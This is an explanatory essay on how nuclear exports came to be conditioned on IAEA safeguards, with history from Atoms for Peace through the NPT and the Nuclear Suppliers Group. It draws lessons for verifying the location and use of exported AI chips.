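# Nuclear supply conditioned on IAEA safeguards as a precedent for governed AI chip exports

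## How the nuclear supply bargain works and why it is compared with AI chips

States that sell nuclear reactors, fuel and equipment usually require the buyer to let inspectors check that they are used peacefully. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It was founded in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such a body to the United Nations. The agency promotes civil nuclear technology and also runs safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Some people now propose a similar exchange for AI chips, in which the best hardware would go to buyers who let an outsider check where it is or how it is being used.

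Safeguards become a condition of nuclear supply in several ways. A supplier government can require them in a cooperation agreement. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) explains that the buyer in such an agreement may renounce military use and open listed facilities and materials to inspection. The IAEA also requires safeguards on projects it assists. Since 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has barred its members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment made specially for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved comes under safeguards. The treaty also commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials for peaceful purposes.

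Inspections burden the buyer, but they also make the sale possible. One benefit of safeguards listed in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021) is that exporters can see that nobody is misusing their goods. Without that assurance, a government would have a hard time defending the export at home.

### The material and the two sensitive technologies

A reactor and a bomb use the same reaction. A neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more atoms. Fissile materials, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, have atoms that even slow neutrons can split. Both are hard to get. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces.

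Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched and treats it as usable in a weapon without further enrichment. A plant that can make reactor fuel can also make weapons material by passing the uranium through the same kind of machine more times, which creates a difficulty for suppliers.

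Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, so used fuel always contains some plutonium. The fuel also contains intensely radioactive waste products, which make it dangerous to handle. Once the plutonium is separated, the owner can put it into new fuel or into a bomb.

A reactor that burns imported fuel is therefore a smaller worry than either kind of plant. The difference shows in the IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished weapon parts. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched or natural uranium. These times assume the state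 has already built and tested everything else it needs.

The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below 20 percent. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common mistake of treating these amounts as a physical minimum. They allow for losses in processing, and Moore notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium. The threshold depends on what member states will pay for as well as on physics, because moving to 4 kg would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it already short of money.

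### How inspectors check

IAEA checks start with the state's declaration of its stock of nuclear material, the design of its facilities, and every import, export and later change. Each plant operator divides the site into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes stock at intervals. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal closing stock. The figures seldom match exactly because every measurement has some error, and accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for". The IAEA takes its own measurements and assesses whether honest error could explain the difference.

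Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power reactor, since the fuel arrives in assemblies that an inspector can count. It is harder at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or a powder. If the plant processes 8 tonnes a year and measures that to within 1 percent, the error can reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So the sensitive plants, which make weapons material accessible, are also the hardest to audit.

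IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A seal will not stop a determined person from opening a container, but it shows afterwards that someone did. During visits, inspectors audit records, measure material, check the seals and take samples from the surroundings that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Most visits are routine, and the IAEA can schedule them or make them at short notice. It can also call for a special inspection if a state's explanations are not enough for it to do its job.

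Inspectors aim to detect diversion sooner when the material is more dangerous. (Diversion means moving a supplied item or material to a forbidden use or user.) According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is still in used fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. The official objective covers diversion "for purposes unknown" as well as to weapons, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb or plans for one. The IAEA has called this wording very important in practice because it means the agency does not have to work out where missing material went.

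If the agency's staff conclude that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The IAEA itself has little power to punish violations, but the Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Inspections burden a state by taking up staff time and by exposing plant designs and production figures that competitors and enemies would like to have. Two provisions of the standard agreement are meant to limit this exposure. The text, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbids the agency to share what it learns beyond what its Board and the staff concerned need to know, unless the Board and all the states directly concerned agree. A state can also ask for a special accounting area around any process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what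 goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

How much of a country all this covers depends on the agreement:

- Item-specific safeguards apply only to the material, facilities and equipment that an agreement lists, and leave the rest of the state's programme uninspected.
- Comprehensive safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including any that the state has failed to declare.
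- The Additional Protocol, an agreement modelled on a 1997 text, gives the IAEA more information and access so that it can look for undeclared activities.

Only India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, still have item-specific agreements. Under these agreements, a state can keep an imported reactor in peaceful use while building weapons elsewhere with domestically made equipment, without breaking any safeguards agreement. By the end of June 2025, 138 states had both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2025).

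### Governed chips and why buyers might avoid them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, which are mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Developers of the largest models run many thousands of these chips together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why regulators look to computing power before data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold advanced chips through export licences, and anyone with access to the machine can count its operations. AI chips are compared with nuclear material mainly for two reasons. Nuclear material has much the same properties, since a state needs visible facilities to make it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and inspectors can weigh it. Both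 goods also have civil uses far larger than the dangerous ones, so buyers and suppliers both lose a great deal if suppliers refuse to sell at all.

A governed chip is an AI accelerator sold with features or duties that let an outside party check where it is or how the buyer uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates checks on the chip's location, the user's identity, and the use. To check location, an inspector can visit the data centre, or a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. To check identity, the exporter searches company filings for hidden owners before it ships. To check use, the exporter compares what the customer has declared with the customer's known line of business, but does not observe what the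 chip computes.

Location checks are the closest to working. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged timed messages backed by physical inspection the most feasible method. It expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also found significant shortcomings that it said had received too little attention. Direct checks on use are further off. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against deliberate tampering. A meter built for the purpose would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Ansari asks only for hardware that shows when someone has broken it, as an IAEA seal does, rather than hardware that nobody can break.

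A buyer who plans to resell chips to a forbidden customer will prefer ungoverned ones, but honest buyers may prefer them too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions the extra power use, heat and delay of governed chips, and the suspicion that a chip which reports to a foreign party does more than its seller admits. Nvidia has played on that suspicion with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The suspicion stems from a fear, shared by nuclear buyers, that a supplier with some control over the equipment can use it in a later dispute unrelated to the original condition.

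US industry groups have argued against the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warned that unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written for another trade association, Flynn expects the bill to push customers towards non-US suppliers. These accounts of what foreign buyers want are second-hand and hardly neutral, since both associations represent companies that the mandate would burden.

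The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. It also argues that American companies could export more chips if regulators could see where the chips went. If so, buyers who accept location checks would get something in return, which would make the arrangement more like the nuclear one.

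### Two tests for any such bargain

Whether the goods are reactors or chips, two separate questions decide if the exchange works. The first is whether a state joins. It will do so if the value of supply, minus the cost of being checked, exceeds its outside option, meaning whatever it can get without accepting the condition: from another supplier, by smuggling, or by making its own. With V for the value of supply, C for the cost of being checked and O for the outside option, the joining test is

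V − C > O.

The second question is whether a state that has joined keeps its word. It will if the gain from cheating (G) is less than the chance of detection (p) times the loss that follows detection (L). The compliance test is

G < p × L.

A hypothetical example shows how the two interact. Suppose supply is worth 100 to a state, inspection reduces that value by 10, and the state's outside option is worth 70. It joins, because 90 is more than 70. Now suppose cheating would gain it 30 and inspectors would catch it half the time. If caught, it would lose 50 from sanctions and another 20 by falling from 90 to its outside option of 70, for a total loss of 70. The expected loss is half of that, or 35, which is more than the gain of 30, so the state complies.

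If a rival supplier raises the outside option to 85, the state still joins, since joining is worth 90. Losing the supply would now cost it only 5, so the loss on detection drops to 55. Half of 55 is 27.5, which is less than 30, so the state joins and cheats. A better outside option thus weakens compliance before it stops any state from joining, so a supplier that only counts signatures will not notice the change.

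Closer inspection raises the chance of detection, but it usually also increases the burden on the state being inspected. In the example, the state would turn to the rival if that burden rose by more than 5. Inspectors also cannot control how much a state loses if it is caught, because that depends on whether other governments act on a report, and some of them may have reactors or chips to sell.

The compliance test also treats most states as more calculating than they are. The IAEA lists deterrence "through the risk of early detection" among the purposes of safeguards but admits that nobody can really measure it. In an older account of the system, the IAEA went further and wrote that deterrence matters "in very few cases, if any", and that inspections mainly serve to assure states about one another, since distrust can lead a state to want the bomb. For a state with no wish to cheat, G is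 zero or less, so the second test is met whatever the inspectors do, but their visits give the state evidence to show its neighbours.

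## Atoms for Peace and the first safeguards, 1946 to 1970

The United States at first tried not to share nuclear technology at all, and only later offered it in return for inspection. In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which forbade exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until effective safeguards existed. The United States had proposed safeguards at the United Nations that June in the Baruch Plan, named after the delegate who presented it. The plan would have given one international authority ownership or management of every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The authority could have punished violators, and no great power could have vetoed its decisions.

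The plan grew out of a US government study that concluded inspectors could not make nationally owned nuclear plants safe enough. The NPT later rested on the opposite premise, as Fischer points out in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and worked there until the early 1980s, so the book is an insider's account. The Soviet Union wanted the steps reversed, with all nuclear weapons destroyed within three months of a treaty and controls worked out afterwards. In any case, Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb. The UN commission on the subject held about 200 sessions and gave up in 1949.

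### Why the United States gave up secrecy

In October 1946 a US delegate suggested another way to keep control. If the United States and its allies held nearly all the world's uranium, countries outside the group "must pay the price of admission", meaning give up nuclear weapons. This was an early form of supply bargain, and it depended on no one outside the group selling uranium. For several years the United States, Britain and Canada bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. Then in 1963 South Africa sold France a large multi-year supply without safeguards. France's earlier talks with Canada had failed because Canada insisted on safeguards, and South Africa charged a third of the Canadian price.

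Secrecy had failed well before that. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although some US officials had expected it to take 20 years, and Britain followed in October 1952. The Netherlands and Norway, which had taken no part in the wartime bomb project, had a reactor running by 1951. American companies worried about losing foreign customers to the British and Canadians. Michel adds in *Constraints Imposed on International Nuclear Trade by Nuclear Export Control Regimes* that secrecy was also a political disadvantage, because the Soviet Union was preparing to share civil nuclear technology with its allies and potential allies.

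### What Eisenhower proposed and what followed

In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly on 8 December that knowledge of the bomb would eventually reach other nations, possibly all of them. He asked the nuclear powers to contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would protect the material and allot it to farming, medicine and especially electricity for "power-starved areas". These contributions would gradually reduce the stocks available for weapons. The speech did not propose supplying reactors in exchange for inspection. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that work could start without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system, the issue on which the Baruch Plan had failed.

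The proposed bank of nuclear material never opened. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The Soviet material was to be low enriched, and 50 kg is less than the 75 kg of uranium-235 in such material that the IAEA now uses as its planning figure for one weapon. Between 1952 and 1960 the US arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700. Civil users did not need a bank either. By 1957 competitive nuclear power was still far off and there was a glut of nuclear material, as Fischer recalled thirty years later in *Looking back*.

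The US government supplied other countries directly instead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 ban with permission to cooperate. Its Section 123 requires an agreement with the buyer's government, known as a 123 agreement, before major nuclear exports. Turkey signed the first in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. Most of them wanted a research reactor at this stage, along with fuel and training. A research reactor is a small machine that produces neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes rather than electricity. Michel counts 26 countries that received research reactors, training and fissile material between 1956 and 1962.

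By 1968, the Soviet Union had its own cooperation agreements with 26 countries. It asked buyers to promise peaceful use and to return used fuel, but it did not ask for inspections. Returning the fuel mattered because it left buyers with nothing to reprocess.

The United States openly sought influence through Atoms for Peace. Senator John Pastore warned that if Moscow were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle." Officials also knew that they were spreading something dangerous. In 1956 John Hall, who ran the international division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should drop the policy. Nobody was sure then that safeguards could work. One task force estimated that a single moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors, and an idea for tagging nuclear material with radioactive markers proved impractical. Hall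 still recommended continuing, because he thought stopping would not prevent the spread of weapons and would leave the market to suppliers who worried less about diversion.

### The Statute and the fight over inspection

Twelve governments drafted the IAEA's Statute in Washington between February and April 1956. A conference in New York approved it that October, and it took effect in July 1957. Member states had to pay their share of the agency's budget but had few other obligations. They did not have to accept inspections or require them of the countries to which they sold.

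Article III.A.5 of the Statute, which the IAEA still operates under, provides for safeguards in three situations:

- The agency itself supplies something or arranges the supply.
- The parties to a deal between states ask the agency to apply safeguards.
- A state asks for safeguards on its own activities.

Delegates expected safeguards to apply mainly to nuclear supplies provided through the IAEA, but the agency handled few significant supplies. In the 1960s, safeguards usually came at the request of the parties to a supply agreement. Buyers sometimes presented the request as their own choice when, as Fischer notes, the seller had made it a condition of supply. Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, proposed a further clause that let a state request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Cynical delegates thought it naive to imagine a government volunteering for inspection,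 but the clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT.

Where safeguards apply, Article XII gives the agency strong rights on paper. The agency can examine the design of a reactor, require operating records and reports, and approve the method for reprocessing fuel. Inspectors "shall have access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. If a state breaks its undertaking and does not correct the breach, the agency's Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of what the state received. The agency can also require a state to deposit with it any plutonium beyond what the state needs for research and its reactors.

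India led the opposition to these provisions. Its chief delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that the plutonium clause would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate every country that took the agency's help. India also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, because importers would face inspection while countries with their own mines would escape it. It objected as well to safeguards that followed the material through each later generation, because a country that accepted help at the start of its programme would never be free of inspectors. Several developing countries compared the system to colonial rule. They had a case, because nobody seriously proposed applying the inspection rules to the nuclear-armed states that were drafting them.

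France and Switzerland brokered a compromise on plutonium. Under the final text, a state that deposits plutonium with the agency can get it back promptly for peaceful use under safeguards. India also secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". Safeguards would therefore apply to the supplied item but not to the rest of the country's programme.

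### CIRUS and Dimona

The Washington group finished its draft on 18 April 1956. In the group's negotiations, Canada had supported the United States in resisting most of India's attempts to weaken safeguards. Ten days later, Canada formally agreed to supply India with a research reactor, with no provision for inspectors.

Canada had agreed to build the reactor the year before, as aid under the Colombo Plan, a development programme for Asia. Under the agreement, as summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, local labour and materials, Canada paid the external costs and trained the staff, and the reactor was to be used only for peaceful purposes. CCNR (1996), a Canadian campaign group, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million. The United States supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. The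 40-megawatt reactor, named CIRUS after Canada, India, Reactor and United States, started up in July 1960. Reactors of this type also produce plutonium efficiently.

Canada could have asked for inspection rights like those the United States was already writing into its own bilateral agreements, which were the model for the IAEA Statute. The usual excuse for not doing so is that the deal came before IAEA safeguards existed, as Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, points out.

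India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test, in 1974, and called the test peaceful. US officials then examined whether India had broken the 1956 heavy-water contract, which allowed only peaceful use. They could not reach a conclusive answer, according to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*. India had also put its own heavy water and some from a third country into the reactor. Without accounting for the material, the peaceful-use promise was hard to enforce even after the test.

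Dimona, the reactor France built for Israel in the Negev desert, was not part of Atoms for Peace. Fischer traces it to the Suez crisis of late 1956, when France, Britain and Israel invaded Egypt and had to withdraw. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, then pressed ahead with a French bomb and decided that France owed Israel the means to make one too. The two governments made their agreement secretly in 1957, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. France supplied reprocessing technology as well as the reactor. Francis Perrin, who then headed the French atomic energy commission, said in 1986 that the French had known the plutonium could be used in a bomb, but had considered that it could also have peaceful uses.

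The American government was late to learn that France was helping Israel build a reactor. In November 1960 an official of the French commission told a US representative that it was not helping Israel to build a power reactor. National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* describes this statement as literally true, because Dimona was not a power reactor, but deliberately misleading. Three weeks later the French foreign minister admitted to the US Secretary of State that France had helped to build a replica of its plant at Marcoule. He said that France would supply the raw materials and receive the plutonium, according to the archive's account, reprinted in Transcend's *U.S. Reveals It Has Known About Israel’s Nuclear Program*. The arrangement would have resembled the Soviet one if both countries had kept to it, but no outsider could check whether they did.

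A US intelligence report in December 1960 concluded that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was connected with weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, say that every later American assessment they know of treated the reprocessing question as open until the late 1960s. US officials wanted the IAEA to monitor the site, but it has never done so, according to Cohen and Burr (2015) in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*. The agency received notice in 1962 and 1963 that South Africa had shipped ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel, with a promise of peaceful use but no safeguards.

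### The first inspection rules

The IAEA opened in 1957 with no safeguards rules, and the United States soon excluded it from the most important market. In 1958 the US government agreed to build power reactors with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European states, and let Euratom do its own inspecting. Sterling Cole, the American who was the IAEA's first director general, protested to President Eisenhower. The American member of the agency's Board wrote that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Eisenhower and the State Department put European unity first, and IAEA inspectors stayed out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The decision also lost the agency a possible ally in the Soviet Union, which distrusted West Germany's nuclear industry more than any other. With no prospect of IAEA inspectors there, the Soviet Union sided with India against safeguards.

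The safeguards system began with a deal between Canada and Japan. Canada in effect donated the uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the Board approved safeguards written for that one case. General rules followed on 31 January 1961 in the agency's information circular INFCIRC/26. They covered reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. CIRUS was well below that limit, but its supply agreement contained only the promise of peaceful use.

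Separate rules for inspectors, approved that June, gave the inspected state a good deal of control. The state could refuse individual inspectors and choose their points of entry and routes. Except in an emergency, the agency had to give at least a week's notice, naming the inspectors and listing the items they would examine. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. By then, CIRUS had been running for about two years, and the United States had been signing cooperation agreements for seven years.

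In June 1963 the Soviet delegate surprised the Board by declaring that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had also had a bad experience as a supplier, having given China extensive help towards a bomb before the two governments fell out. Fischer thinks the main cause of the Soviet shift was West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

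With both superpowers in favour, the Board approved a broader safeguards system, INFCIRC/66, in 1965. It covered reactors of any size, and the Board extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The safeguards were still item-specific.

The United States began to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements, except those with Euratom. Every partner but Japan objected strenuously at first, because they knew the American inspectors and were on friendly terms with them, whereas the IAEA might send nationals of a hostile state. They gave in because many agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American supplies. This is the clearest evidence from the period that a supplier could obtain inspection as a condition of supply. But these states had already accepted inspection by the United States, so the episode shows that a supplier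 could change who inspected, not that it could persuade a state that refused inspection outright.

In June 1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and two pilot reprocessing plants. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.27 million in 1970.

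### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which entered into force on 5 March 1970, extended inspection from imported items to all peaceful nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons. These states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards whether or not they import anything, so buying another reactor adds little to their burden of inspection.

Article III.2 of the NPT requires suppliers to make safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. The rule also covers sales to countries outside the treaty, but it requires safeguards only on the material involved, not on everything the buyer owns. India could therefore stay out of the NPT and keep importing under item-specific safeguards. The treaty also left suppliers to work out which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Of the five states with nuclear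 weapons, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had joined, so the rule did not bind France, which had supplied Dimona.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out what buyers got in return for promising not to make nuclear weapons. It includes a commitment to exchange equipment and materials, and affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes as long as a state keeps that promise. It names no quantities and does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. A buyer can read it as an entitlement to the technology, while a supplier can answer that it does not require any particular sale.

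A committee of 48 states spent June 1970 to March 1971 working out how to inspect an entire country. The Board approved the result, INFCIRC/153, as the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, and a corrected text followed in 1972. Inspection covered more under the new model, but inspectors had less access. Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 could apply to plants and equipment, while the new model covered only nuclear material. On routine visits, inspectors would go to agreed "strategic points" within sites the state had declared. They could go further in a special inspection if the state consented or the Board judged it urgent and essential.

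The large industrial buyers had pressed for these limits, with NPT ratification as their leverage. Japan and the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify until they knew exactly what inspection would involve. Japan and Euratom each obtained special arrangements that gave their own inspection systems a role. IAEA negotiators justified the arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" because the purpose was to get West Germany and Japan into the treaty. The Euratom states ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

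### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

Critics had seen the danger from the beginning. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complained to the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the plan would spread weapons-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, then an adviser to Dulles, had to tell Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than he did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would prevent this, the best the Americans could offer was that "ways could be found". In 1955, at a huge United Nations scientific conference in Geneva that the United States had proposed, governments competed to release nuclear secrets, and France published the method for reprocessing used fuel. The British writer Leonard Beaton remarked in 1966 that it would take a social psychologist to explain why nuclear powers thought that spreading the industry would make the world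 safer.

Fischer defends Atoms for Peace by arguing that nuclear technology was spreading anyway. The choice in 1953 was between trying to stop the spread and trying to attach conditions to it, and only the American government wanted to lead on conditions. On this view, the programme's lasting product was the inspection system. Governments that had been shocked at the idea of foreign officials inside their laboratories accepted inspectors within about fifteen years, and by the time of the NPT the IAEA had rules and some experience in applying them. Fischer also doubts that export controls determined which states sought the bomb, and gives more weight to how secure those states felt.

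That defence works well for Dimona, which France would presumably have built even without Eisenhower's speech. It works less well for CIRUS, because the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water under contract, and because training cannot be inspected or returned like used fuel. Scholars have since tried to measure how far civil assistance encouraged weapons programmes, but they have not settled the question. The dates also weaken the claim that inspection controlled the spread. CIRUS had been making plutonium for nearly a decade when the NPT came into force, and the treaty gave inspectors no right to enter the reactor unless India chose to join.

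## India's test, the supplier guidelines and full-scope safeguards, 1974 to 1992

On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion with plutonium from CIRUS, its Canadian-supplied reactor. India called the explosion peaceful, and the reactor agreement had not expressly ruled out peaceful explosions. A month later the Canadian foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, asked US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger how anyone could stop the technology from spreading, and what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. Kissinger seems to have had no answer, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). He admitted that American safeguards on the heavy water in CIRUS had been "lousy".

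American officials were in no hurry to establish whether that heavy water had helped to make the device. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, an internal memo of August 1974, favoured clearing the matter up, but only after Washington had finished seeking assurances from India about Tarapur, a power station near Bombay that ran on American fuel. The United States had a continuing contract to supply India, so it had something to lose by accusing its customer. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar, 2019) points out that by the summer of 1976 the US government could no longer deny that its supplies might have gone into the test.

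### The trigger list

Suppliers had begun to tighten their rules before India's test. Between 1971 and 1974, officials from 15 states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on which equipment the NPT meant by "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. They also wanted every seller to follow the same conditions, so that none could win an order by asking for less inspection. Their list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. It covers nuclear material, reactors and their main parts, and plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and heavy water.

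To import nuclear supplies, a state without nuclear weapons that has not joined the NPT must accept three conditions, which the Zangger Committee (2026) restated in a paper for that year's NPT conference. The state must not divert the material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on what it imports and on the material that passes through the plant concerned, and must not re-export to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards too. The committee is informal and its decisions are not legally binding. Members apply them through their own export controls, and have had to keep extending the list of items covered as technology changed, most recently in November 2025.

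The members had agreed on all this in 1972, but the first eight governments did not notify the agency until August 1974, three months after India's test. IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) names the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada among them. France was not among them because it had refused to join the NPT and so stayed out of a committee whose job was to interpret that treaty. A US government committee had warned in March 1974 that other suppliers might ignore the list if they thought France would sell the same goods without safeguards. The list covered equipment but not know-how, so a supplier could teach a customer to build an enrichment plant without triggering safeguards.

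### The London talks

The March 1974 committee had recommended talks among suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology before India's test made the idea more urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a direct response to the test. Kissinger approved secret talks that August. Seven governments first met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

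The French largely set the terms, because the West Germans and Japanese were unlikely to take part without France. Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, that its meetings would be confidential, and that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed. French officials had predicted that the result would be the least common denominator, and the senior American negotiator, George Vest, agreed that this was "the nature of such activities."

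The main dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear programme the safeguards should cover. Canada, whose reactor had made India's plutonium, wanted full-scope safeguards, under which a supplier would sell only to states that opened all their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA. France objected that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that, like France, had chosen not to sign the treaty. It also feared that developing countries would see the suppliers as a cartel of nuclear haves. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British archives, reports that before the September 1975 meeting British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of full-scope safeguards and thought two more would follow if France did.

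Britain proposed a compromise it called "contamination", in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. This would have spread inspection through a country one plant at a time, but American officials doubted it would work. Kissinger would not risk losing France over the issue, and Canada gave way. In 1977 the new US president, Jimmy Carter, reversed Kissinger's policy and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. By then West Germany, which had a large contract with Brazil to protect, was opposing them alongside France.

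Fifteen governments sent the agreed guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978. IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), better known as INFCIRC/254, lists what a supplier should do before selling to a state without nuclear weapons:

- Obtain a formal government assurance that rules out any nuclear explosive device, which removes the excuse India had used.
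- Transfer trigger-list items only under IAEA safeguards.
- Agree with the buyer on how to protect the items from theft.
- Require consent before the buyer passes on sensitive items, or uses a supplied enrichment plant to go above 20 percent.
- "Exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and weapons-usable material.

The guidelines also covered know-how. A state that imported an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it started up over at least the next 20 years. The guidelines presumed that such a plant used the supplier's technology, so nobody had to prove that it was copied. They did not specify how much restraint was enough, and the members' only promise on full-scope safeguards was to reconsider their requirements "whenever appropriate". Any change to the guidelines required unanimous consent.

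Several governments attached their own letters. Poland and Czechoslovakia wrote that they would sell only to states that had all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and the Soviet Union promised to keep pressing the others to agree. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland admitted that they did not yet have the laws to control technology transfers.

### The US Act of 1978

The U.S. Congress did not wait for France. It passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act almost unanimously, and Carter signed it on 10 March 1978. The Act rewrote the terms for 123 agreements. A new agreement with a state without nuclear weapons had to include, among other things:

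- IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, for as long as it wanted US supply.
- Safeguards on the supplied items for as long as the state held them, even if the agreement ended.
- A promise not to use them for any explosive device or other military purpose.
- A US right to take the items back, with any weapons-usable material they had produced, if the state exploded a device or ended IAEA safeguards.
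- A US veto over passing the items on to anyone else.

Congress also applied the full-scope condition to existing customers, whatever the terms of their contracts. The condition covered licence applications filed more than 18 months after the Act, and shipments that would begin after 24 months. The president could waive it if refusing an export would seriously harm US efforts against proliferation or otherwise endanger national security. Congress could then overrule the president by a vote of both houses within 60 sitting days.

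For most customers this changed little, since members of the NPT already had comprehensive safeguards. But a state outside the treaty would now have to accept inspectors at all its nuclear facilities instead of at one power station, in return for fuel that was worth no more than before. It would also have to give up any weapons option it wanted to keep open.

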